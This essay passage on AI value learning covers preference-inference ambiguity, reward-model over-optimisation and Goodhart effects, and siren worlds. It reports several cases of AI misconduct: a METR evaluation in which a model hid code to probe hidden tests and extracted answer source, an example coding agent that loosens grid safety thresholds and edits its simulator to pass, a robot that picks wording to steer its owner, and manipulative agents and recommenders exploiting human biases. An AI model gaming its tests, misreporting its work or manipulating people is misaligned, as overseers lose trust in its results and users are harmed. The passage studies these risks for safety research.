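Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this ambiguity is completely general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she values, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. The planner contains all of her rationality and all of her biases. A pair (p, R) fits her actual policy π if

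p(R) = π

For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can output the same policy whatever reward function it receives. Watching the owner therefore can't rule out any values, even a wish to see her papers burned.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three explanations in the table degenerate. The fully rational one has a reward function that gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The fully anti-rational one reverses the sign of every reward, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. The indifferent one sets every reward to zero, and its planner produces her behaviour regardless of reward. Most people would consider only the fourth explanation, or a sensible version of the first, a plausible account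 of a human.

A system that acts on its guess can face severe consequences. Regret is how far the system's result falls short of the best it could have achieved, measured by the person's true reward function. Using an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the system does, its regret is at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward function that fits the evidence.

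### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

Any set of observations fits many theories, and scientists usually prefer the simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the shortest program that reproduces all of the owner's behaviour is a million bits long. Any pair that fits also reproduces her behaviour when p is applied to R, so no such pair can be much shorter than a million bits. A degenerate pair needs only the million-bit program and a few extra lines, perhaps 100 bits, so it is among the simplest explanations available. Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude the indifferent pair either, because it runs about as fast as the behaviour program alone.

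Simplicity also fails to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. Any reasonable pair of planner and reward function has a counterpart in which the reward function is reversed and the planner reverses it back before using it. Both pairs produce the same behaviour, and their descriptions are almost the same length.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a reasonable explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones because it has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation has to identify this as a bias and include its size for each product, while a degenerate one only has to reproduce the purchases. Judgments about what is irrational also differ between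 cultures, and people assess even their own values differently when the order of the questions changes.

There are good reasons to doubt this step. If a person's behaviour results from her values and her way of choosing, the shortest description of it might be a description of those two things. The argument would also imply that simplicity can't divide the history of the universe into physical laws and initial conditions, which seems false. But a brain may not store values and planning methods separately, in which case its shortest description wouldn't separate them either. And even if the reasonable pair were the simplest, reversing both the values and the way of choosing would produce a pair about as simple.

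### What better prediction leaves open

These results assume that the learner already knows the person's policy perfectly, so more observation can't help. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes the same assumption in his "easy goal inference problem". In this problem, a system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considers even this version wide open.

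Christiano explains that accurate prediction is the wrong target. A system with a perfect model of a doctor could do exactly what she would do, mistakes included. To do better, it would need a model of her errors to identify which parts of her behaviour to discard. Developers can't train such a model simply by rewarding accurate predictions, because a predictor has to reproduce good and bad decisions alike. Christiano accepts that a simple error model is enough for narrow tasks in which people act almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that it would be enough for designing a city or running a company.

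The error models in use are simple. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, list the most common ones, which treat behaviour as optimal or as optimal with some randomness. One of the random versions, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people are more likely to choose better options. They point out that the real relationship between people's preferences and behaviour is much more complicated than any of these models.

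The formula usually used to fit RLHF reward models is also a Boltzmann model. Suppose raters in a hurry pick the longer of two equally good answers 73% of the time. The fitted reward model will then score the longer answer one point higher, as though raters valued length, because the formula can represent random mistakes but not systematic ones.

Reward models can exaggerate people's biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and AI judges on answers that differed in superficial features. The models preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time. Across all the features tested, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. On average, the features correlated positively with trained models' preferences (+0.36) but slightly negatively with people's (−0.12).

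A judge can choose an answer for a good reason and still teach the model something bad. In an example from *Alignment Tampering* (2026), both answers suggest risky actions, but the one that shows an unwanted bias is slightly less harmful. An AI judge picks that answer because it is less harmful, but training on that choice also favours the bias.

### How more data can strengthen a mistake

If a learner's model of human error is wrong, more evidence can make it more confident in a false conclusion. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans illustrate this with a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work has a utility of -1 for her, and the system has to infer how much she values finishing it. She relaxes for eight days and does the work on the last.

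A person puts off a task for eight days and finishes it on the ninth, whereas a fully rational person would do it on the first day or not at all. After six days, a system that assumes she is rational apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finishes it, the system attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returns almost to where it began. A second system also allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate costs and pleasures too much weight, and it never assigns a high probability to her not caring. Both systems received the same evidence, but for most of the nine days it made the first system's estimate worse.

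Steinhardt and Evans also discuss mistakes about what a person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a system that assumes she knew the opening hours may infer that she wanted a walk. If someone else keeps forgetting his password, the system may infer that he likes resetting it. Better inference can help with these cases as long as the designers let the system consider ignorance as an explanation. A capable system could then work out, for example, that people often don't know opening hours.

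Long-term plans are harder to recognise. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that concludes she enjoys boring work will predict her correctly on 99% of days. A system that understands her goal might do worse if it makes a few small errors about how she pursues it. Steinhardt and Evans accept that a good enough predictor might notice that she works differently from someone who enjoys the work. But they caution that explanations of the true mechanism have sometimes predicted worse than cruder ones, citing language models that ignored grammatical structure and outperformed those that used it.

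*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines what a system can infer, under different assumptions, about the preferences of a person who is still learning to act well. If the system can assume only that her average performance will approach that of the best strategy, it can infer which action she prefers in each situation, but in general nothing about how she ranks the others. If it can assume that she is Boltzmann-rational, the error in its estimate of her whole reward function is bounded. But a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would have to know exactly how valuable each action is, which is unrealistic for people.

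A system can sometimes learn more about people's biases by experimenting than by only observing. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that when a bias distorts people's actions in a fixed way, it can be impossible to distinguish biased users from unbiased ones by their actions alone, however long the system observes them. When a bias depends on what the user believes, as confirmation bias does, the system can distinguish the two groups by intervening, for instance by removing all rewards for a while. But a system that can arrange situations to study people's biases can also arrange the situation in which it asks them what they want, which could influence their answers.

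### Choosing the wording that produces the easier answer

People often choose differently when the same outcomes are described differently. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's classic 1981 example, people tend to prefer saving 200 of 600 lives for certain to gambling on saving everyone, but they tend to prefer the gamble when the certain option is described as letting 400 people die.

Suppose the household robot's owner has 600 family photographs on a failing disk. Plan A rescues 200 for certain. Plan B has a one-in-three chance of rescuing all 600 and otherwise rescues none, so each plan rescues 200 on average. The robot can tell her either that plan A saves 200 photographs or that it loses 400. The robot scores 10 points for carrying out the plan she picks, minus an effort penalty of 1 for plan A, which is quick, or 6 for plan B, which takes all night. Its score doesn't depend on whether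 the gamble succeeds, so plan A is worth 9 to the robot and plan B is worth 4.

| How the robot describes plan A | Chance that she picks A | Robot's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| "Saves 200" | 80% | 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.0 |
| Either wording, chosen by coin toss | 55% | 6.75 |
| "Loses 400" | 30% | 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.5 |

By choosing the first wording over the third row's, the robot gains 2.5 points. If q₁ and q₂ are the chances that she picks A under the two wordings, and u(A) and u(B) are what the plans are worth to the robot, the gain is

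(q₁ − q₂) × (u(A) − u(B))

When the owner's answer depends on the wording of the question and one answer is easier for the robot to satisfy, the robot has a reason to choose wording that leads her to that answer. A better model of the owner increases the gain. If the robot finds a description that makes her choose plan A 95% of the time, its expected score rises to 8.75, but the owner doesn't benefit because her photographs are no safer.

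This differs from the leading question about the desk, where the owner already knew whether she needed her piles of paper and the robot's wording hid the answer. Here the robot says nothing false and makes no lasting change to her preferences. She may sincerely endorse either plan, and there may be no further fact about which she really prefers. Armstrong and colleagues' uninfluenceable learner would need a rule for how much each wording distorts her answers, so designers would again have to decide what counts as a mistake.

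A company could also profit from the same reversal repeatedly. Suppose it charges the owner £1 to change plans. It describes plan A as a loss, so she pays to switch to B. It then describes A as a gain, so she pays to switch back. Ten rounds cost her £20 and leave her with the plan she started with. A real customer would soon notice, but might not if a system spread the reversals across many purchases.

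### Profiting from people without giving them value

In the photograph example, the robot at least carries out a plan that the owner chose. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) models a system that can succeed by making people worse off. Each day, a recommender picks one of 1,000 videos for a user and scores a point if the user watches to the end. Every video has five features that relate to what the user enjoys, such as genre, and five that exploit irrationality, such as cliffhangers. The user has five matching preferences and five matching weaknesses.

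The distance between the video and the user's preferences is Δ_R, and the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses is Δ_p. The chance that the user finishes the video is

exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

The benefit to the user is 10 − 100Δ_R², where zero is the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time. Only a match with the user's preferences counts as a benefit, so tricks help the recommender but not the user.

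Two invented videos show how these measures can diverge. The first suits the user well but uses few effective tricks, with Δ_R² = 0.05 and Δ_p² = 0.8. The user finishes it about 43% of the time and gains 5 from it. The second suits the user less well but uses better tricks, with Δ_R² = 0.15 and Δ_p² = 0.1. The user finishes it about 78% of the time and loses 5. A system that maximises completed views will recommend the second video.

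Gorman and Armstrong averaged their results over 150 simulated users. With a system that knew both their preferences and their weaknesses, users finished about 77% of the videos, and their average benefit was about −2.4. With an aligned system, which always picked the video that best matched the user's preferences, users finished only about 46%, but their average benefit was about +3.

They also tested systems with partial knowledge. A system that knew only users' preferences and one that knew only their weaknesses were equally good at getting views, but the one that knew weaknesses did more harm at first. It became less harmful as it learned preferences, while the other became more harmful as it learned weaknesses. A system that began with no knowledge fell between them. As they learned, all three approached the result of the system that knew everything.

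The model supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. Gorman and Armstrong stipulate that tricks never benefit the user, and the harmful systems try to maximise views, not the user's values. A system with the right goal could know all of the user's weaknesses and still choose the video the user would enjoy most. But Gorman and Armstrong expect developers to find the right assumptions by trial and error, so a system may learn how to exploit people before its goal is right. They recommend that systems learn values directly instead of learning biases first and then deducing values from behaviour.

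This advice is hard to follow because a system that learns from people's behaviour needs a model of human error to interpret that behaviour correctly, and it can use the same model to find where people are easiest to exploit. Greater capability could also make old data more dangerous. In another simulation, the recommender received one true fact about the user's preferences or weaknesses each time the user rejected a video. At first it did no better than the system with no knowledge, but it soon performed almost as well as the one with complete knowledge. Gorman and Armstrong warn that a system with a lot of data could improve just as suddenly if it learned what the data meant.

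### Experiments with human and AI judges

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), 233 people each talked to one of three AI agents about financial decisions, such as purchases, or emotional ones, such as how to resolve a conflict. One agent was neutral and tried to benefit them, another was instructed to influence them covertly, and the third was also given a set of established psychological tactics for doing so.

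| Agent | Shifted towards harmful options, financial | Shifted towards harmful options, emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative, with psychological tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The manipulative agents had a large effect, but the added tactics made no apparent difference. Perhaps the model had already learned them, or perhaps they matter less than persistence and fluent argument. Either way, the experiment is weak evidence that more knowledge of human irrationality makes a system better at exploiting it. The manipulative agents were also following instructions, as were Hackenburg and colleagues' AI persuaders.

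Replacing human judges with AI models doesn't remove the problem. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used AI judges' scores to train a model that writes introductory text for a second model. The second model's answers then scored higher, even with judges not used in the training.

AI judges can have the same inconsistencies as people. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave models choices like the one about the photographs and recorded 11,519 decisions. Before deciding, a model could read up to four of seven cards with more information about the options. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option when the wording described gains instead of losses.

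| Model | Gap with no cards | Gap with up to four cards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 66 |

More information reduced the gap in most models. But the prompt format also changed, and most of the cards favoured the safe option, which could have led models to choose it under either wording. In a group of 198 students, the gap was 19 points for decisions they made after reading at most one card. This comparison is less reliable because the students always saw the gain scenarios first and each topic appeared in only one wording.

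None of the six models reasoned at length before answering. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 2026 comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, in which the wording affected conversational models but not reasoning models. More capable judges may therefore be harder to exploit in this way, but the people who use them would be no more consistent.

### What people themselves consider a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of learning human values. People constantly judge one another's preferences and errors, and often agree. Behaviour alone can't justify these judgments, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what they call normative assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. A system could use the same assumptions if designers found a way to supply them.

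The most direct way is to ask. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which axioms of choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, such as the rule that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z. The participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choice that broke a rule they had endorsed. Many changed the choice to fit the rule. The household robot could likewise show its owner both descriptions of plan A and ask which decision she stands by. This would also stop the robot from gaining by showing her only one description.

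This only works where people regard the inconsistency as a mistake. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) raises the possibility that some people break the axioms deliberately and consider it rational. It also observes that experiments like Nielsen and Rehbeck's involve some "education" or "preaching". In a 1974 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people sometimes changed their minds about which answer to a puzzle about risk was rational after hearing an argument for one of the answers. A persuasive system could therefore influence both people's first answers and their views about which of those answers were mistakes.

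When someone's answers conflict, a system could also try to preserve her freedom to decide later instead of choosing between them, as a reader of Christiano's essay suggested. That would be sensible for an assistant planning a holiday, but it is less useful with a failing disk, because waiting could mean losing all the photographs.

### What capable models know about human error

The training data of current language models includes a lot of psychology and many everyday remarks about people acting against their own interests, so these models should contain much more information about human error than the simple noise models do. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,648 people that tested part of this knowledge. Participants made classic decisions through a chatbot, after either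 a few easy yes-or-no questions or a tiring series of comparisons. They showed framing effects and a bias towards keeping existing arrangements, and the tiring conversation made these biases stronger for some decisions.

Models that received the participants' demographic details and earlier conversation had mixed success at predicting individual choices, but their predictions reproduced the group's biases and how the tiring conversation strengthened them. The GPT-4 family did better than the newer GPT-5, so this kind of knowledge doesn't always improve with general capability. Pilli and Nallur hope that such predictions will help chatbots support better decisions. A chatbot with a different goal could use the same predictions to work out when a user is tired enough to accept a bad offer.

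Predicting a biased choice is also different from deciding what the person wanted. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes modelling people to predict their behaviour from modelling them to find preferences that a system could satisfy. A language model can attempt both, since people often write about choices they regret. To use such remarks, a system has to assume that people are usually right about their own errors. Observation can't prove this assumption, but it is much weaker and more plausible than assuming that people act rationally.

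Developers could also train a system on cases where people's goals are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes this approach, in which a system learns how people's behaviour relates to known rewards. For instance, an experimenter who pays participants for points knows roughly what they want and can measure how they fall short. The system could then apply what it has learned to people whose goals are unknown. This replaces a hand-written error model with evidence, but the evidence applies only if people make the same kinds of mistakes in their marriages and careers as they do when playing for points.

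### Whether psychology can keep up

Christiano thinks that progress in cognitive science could conceivably solve the goal inference problem, but is more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined. He attributes a more hopeful view to Stuart Russell, who helped originate inverse reinforcement learning: the problem may be hard in the limit, but cognitive science might advance fast enough that people always understand human values well enough for the AI systems of the time. Christiano finds this mostly plausible if the method has to work only for a short period, or if AI systems do much of the research in cognitive science.

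How good a model of human error has to be depends on what the system using it does. A model that is adequate for a driving assistant may be far from adequate for a system that plans a city, where the consequences are wider and people disagree more about what a sensible choice would be. If developers give more capable systems broader decisions, psychology has to improve just to keep the risk of misreading people the same. AI researchers could speed up the parts of psychology that experiments can settle, such as how much a change of wording shifts people's choices, but when someone answers differently under two wordings, they could not settle by experiment alone which answer is the mistake.

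## Strong search over imperfectly learned values

A learner is unlikely to remove every error from its estimate U. A system that compares many plans and carries out the one with the highest U will therefore tend to choose a plan that U overrates. This happens even when U is right on average, because a plan can rank first by being good, by having a large error in its favour, or both.

### How picking the highest score selects for error

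Suppose that U = V + error for every option, where V and the error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The system picks the option with the highest U out of 1,000. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24. U is the sum of two independent standard normal variables, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, and the chosen option's U averages about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. V and the error contribute equally to the variation in U, so each accounts for about 2.3 of that score on average.

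The system therefore gets half the value it predicted. But 2.3 is still much better than an average option, which is worth 0. With errors of this kind, harder search helps, and a search through a million options raises V to 3.4.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When V and the error are independent and normal with mean 0, an option that scores u has an expected true value of

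u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If better inference halves the error's standard deviation, V's share rises from 50% to 80%, and the best of 1,000 options is worth about 2.9.

The result changes completely if large errors are more common. Suppose errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, and the chance of an error larger than x in size is 1/x² for any x above 1. Three quarters of the errors are then smaller than 2 in size, but one in 10,000 is larger than 100.

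| Options searched | U of the winner, normal errors | V of the winner, normal errors | U of the winner, heavy-tailed errors | V of the winner, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 13 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 40 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1,250 | 0.004 |

With heavy-tailed errors, nearly all of the gain in U is error, and widening the search from 100 options to a million makes the result worse. In a large enough pool, some option has an error too big for any realistic difference in V to outweigh. The system then picks the option with the largest error, and that option's V is no better than average.

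*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error is independent of V and its tail is sufficiently heavier than V's, expected V eventually returns to its ordinary average as the required U rises. If the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, expected V keeps rising.

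They also looked at the scores of two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and a program that searched for text with extreme scores found nothing dramatic. This is moderately good news for current RLHF, though light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them, and later reward models could differ.

In both of these examples, search can at worst waste effort, because an independent error leaves V at or above average. The household robot's shredding plan, by contrast, does damage because its high score comes from destroying the papers. Kwa and colleagues doubt that error and true value are independent in practice. The hazard therefore depends on how hard the system searches, how often large errors occur, and whether those errors come with harm.

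### Over-optimising a reward model

To measure what happens in RLHF, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive. Its scores, which they called the gold reward, stood in for V. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and then had language models search for answers that the smaller models scored highly.

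The two methods were reinforcement learning and best-of-n, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept rising. This is reward-model over-optimisation, a case of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...".

To measure how far search had moved a model from its original behaviour, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the model answers exactly as before. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold reward followed

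best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly search helps at first, and β how quickly errors offset that gain. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, equivalent to picking the best of about 1,400 answers, and returns to zero at d = 5. Halving β moves the peak to d = 5 and doubles its height. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

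The size of the model doing the searching mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less than a 1.2-billion one because it started from better answers, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, and their gold model left out human error. They also warned that the curves might not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

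Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found a clearer danger from capability. They built four environments with faulty rewards and varied the agents' model size, training time, action precision and observation quality. More capable agents often achieved a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. In some cases, the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold, so tests of slightly weaker agents would have given little warning. The two studies are compatible because they made different comparisons. Longer training and more precise actions directly extend what an agent can find, while Gao and colleagues compared models of different sizes that had moved the same distance from their starting points.

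### What later research changed

Over-optimisation doesn't require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods such as direct preference optimisation. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, and smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. In these methods the same model learns the preferences and acts on them, so extra size also improves how well it infers them, which may outweigh any increase in search.

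The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that over-optimisation occurs across training methods and model sizes. It also reports that evaluators that reason better are not necessarily more robust against over-optimisation.

The most useful recent addition concerns data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of human comparisons can support. If M is the number of comparisons, K is the limit on KL divergence and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the achievable gain in V grows roughly as

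√(min{K, log(pM)})

Increasing K beyond about log(pM) adds nothing and risks over-optimisation. For best-of-n, K is close to log n, so the number of answers a system can usefully search grows only in rough proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. The gain grows far more slowly. If p is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million increases the gain by about 41%, and doubling the gain at 1,000 would take a trillion comparisons.

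They tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge. As in the 2022 experiments, a model replaced human judges. The largest gain each smaller reward model could support closely followed the predicted curve. For the smallest reward model, a curve in log M fitted about as well as one in √(log M), so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. The result matters for value learning because computing power can widen a search much faster than people can supply judgments.

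Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a system that searches without limit for the outcome with the highest U. One of their examples is a coding agent that manages an energy grid's software and scores well for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent that acted at random would be unlikely to get a code change accepted.

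They prove, under certain conditions, that U must contain at least

D / p

bits of information about V to be safe. Here p is the highest average chance with which a capable system could bring about any one outcome, and D measures how far the required standard is above what the system would achieve by pursuing an unrelated goal.

They expect this amount to be impossibly large, but it depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose the required standard is 0.5, on a scale where 1 is the best possible outcome, and pursuing an unrelated goal would achieve about 0.01. D is then about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, U needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so people would have to make millions of them, which is expensive but possible. If p is one in a trillion, they would have to make trillions. The theorem assumes that learning the value of one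 outcome gives no information about any other outcome or, in an extended version, about any outcome outside the same group. Real learners generalise more than that, so the theorem identifies a way strong search can fail but doesn't prove that it must.

### Siren worlds

In 2014, Armstrong described what could go wrong if a system searched through whole possible futures and people approved the one they liked best. He imagined a malicious AI that could only design future worlds for people to inspect. It would design "siren worlds", which seem irresistibly attractive but hide enormous suffering in details too complicated for any inspector to examine. He argued that even without this AI, an unrestricted search through all possible worlds would find siren worlds if they are possible, and that they would score very highly by the inspectors' criteria.

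Truly good worlds would also score highly, and there might be more of them, since a siren world needs extra machinery to conceal its suffering. Armstrong answered that the search would still favour "marketing worlds", which are designed entirely to pass the inspection, without hiding anything in particular. A population of puppets could spend all its time displaying happiness, which happy people don't do, so the puppets would score higher on any test of how happy people appear.

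One commenter objected that if U is the best available estimate of V, the world with the highest U is still the best bet. Even if U and V peak in different places, V need not be low where U peaks. Armstrong accepted this but replied that maximizing a score usually takes resources away from everything else. If people want apples and the score counts bananas, the world with the most bananas probably has no apples.

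Another commenter thought the argument was a convoluted way of saying that maximising the wrong thing gives the wrong result, and was horrified by remedies that involve pursuing the wrong goal less effectively. Armstrong replied that nobody has the right goal available.

The table of normal and heavy-tailed errors helps settle the first dispute. If errors are normal, the commenter is right and the option with the highest U is the best choice, but if they are heavy-tailed, a system does better by searching less, as Armstrong recommends. The top-scoring option is worse than average only if achieving a high score also lowers V, as in his apples and bananas example. The thought experiment makes such errors plausible for a search over entire worlds, but it gives no estimate of how common they are.

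### Agents that aim at a good evaluation

In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against AI designs in which one part proposes plans, another grades them, and the first aims for the highest possible grade. In his comparison, a child who wants his mother to judge that he is working hard gains by finding ways to fool her, while a child who wants to work hard gains nothing by fooling her.

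Turner concluded that an agent that maximises a grader's output is searching for plans that the grader overrates, whatever the grader is supposed to measure. He applied this to some forms of indirect normativity, including an AI that looks for the plan an idealised version of humanity would rate most highly. Even if the grader were reasonably smarter than the agent, he put the chance that designers would fail to secure it against the agent at about 90%.

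A reader replied that the second child could make terrible mistakes too. He might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hard-working. Turner agreed, but pointed out that this child isn't trying to find plans that he will misjudge.

That difference is real, but it doesn't remove selection for error. Anyone who compares plans by how good they look will tend to choose an overrated one, and the second child is safer mainly because he considers only a few. Turner described in detail how such a mind might work, but he called the account speculative, and it isn't a tested method for building one. He also excluded ordinary training from his argument, because rewarding a system for good behaviour shapes its habits without necessarily making high grades its goal. His argument therefore applies most strongly to systems that plan with U as their explicit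 target, as Dewey's value learner does.

### A model that exploited its scorer

In a 2026 test, a capable model clearly exploited the way people scored it. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. From the results, METR estimates the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time.

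METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR's definition of cheating included exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task ruled out. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated such attempts.

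| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The same attempts produced a horizon at least 23 times as long when METR accepted the scorer's results as when it enforced the rules. METR considers none of the three figures robust and believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

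People wrote these tests, so the case isn't direct evidence about learned values. METR also didn't isolate the effect of capability by comparing otherwise similar models. But a system that can find a hole in a test suite has the kind of ability it would need to find one in a reward model, and professional evaluators had failed to eliminate the holes in these tests.

### What the remedies give up

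The most direct remedy is to search less. Armstrong suggested choosing at random among acceptable worlds instead of taking the one with the highest score. Applied to the two invented error distributions, with "acceptable" meaning the top tenth by U, this gives:

| How the system chooses | V with normal errors | V with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 options | 2.3 | 0.12 |
| Random choice from the top tenth | 1.2 | 0.85 |

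Limited search protects well against heavy-tailed errors, but it loses nearly half the benefit if the errors are normal, and designers rarely know which kind they have. Armstrong also suggested considering only the futures that could follow from 25 yes-or-no decisions. That leaves about 33 million worlds, probably too few to include a marketing world by chance, provided none of the decisions activates a system that optimizes for passing the inspection.

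Developers of language models usually limit search by penalising KL divergence from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that this worked much like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold reward achieved at a given divergence, although other training settings might have changed the result. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can also fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. For example, a model could answer as before 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise give an answer that scores 10,000. Its average score would rise by about 10, but it would diverge little from the original model, provided such answers weren't too rare there. Capping the scores would prevent this, but an exceptionally good answer couldn't score above the cap either.

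Marklund and colleagues show that limited search is usually beneficial. According to what they call Goldilocks' Law, even a U with very little information about V can improve on uninformed behaviour, if designers choose U well and limit the search enough. But a system restricted to behaviour near what people already know is less likely to discover how to do things they can't yet do, such as curing cancer, which are a large part of the reason for building very capable systems.

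A second approach penalises options whose value is uncertain. Developers can train several reward models and lower an answer's score when the models' scores differ, a method that *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes as a practical direction. An answer that exploits a quirk of one model will then usually lose to other answers, but so will some excellent answers, because the models' scores are also likely to differ on anything unlike their training data. The penalty offers no protection when the models share an error. If the household robot had three estimates of what its owner wants, all learned from remarks that never mentioned shredding, all three could put the value of shredding at 12. The penalty would also miss biases that the raters share. According to the title of a 2023 study cited by Aouad and colleagues, ensembles of reward models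 "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Repeated retraining attacks the errors themselves. After a limited amount of search, people judge the new outputs, and developers train a fresh reward model before searching further. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add

β · d · log k

to the final gold reward. Going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight, so each further improvement takes twice as many rounds. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which they had not tested. Even then, retraining does nothing about the part of the gain that search loses to ordinary noise, like the missing half in the normal example.

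Marklund and colleagues also favour updating U while the system acts, since it could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and people could object to what they see. But the system could then influence the people who give the feedback. People must also keep supplying judgments, and they will be judging outputs that the system selected for scoring well. Retraining works best when a mistake is visible and easy to undo. A chatbot's bad answer can become useful training data, but if the robot has already shredded the papers, its owner's complaint can only prevent it from shredding more.

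## Extrapolating values past what people can check

Retraining corrects a system only if people can recognise a bad result. Some designers have proposed systems that would act on extrapolated values, the values people would hold if they knew more and reflected more carefully. Nobody holds these values yet, so people can't check the system's estimate of them by asking themselves whether they like the result.

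### Why anyone would extrapolate

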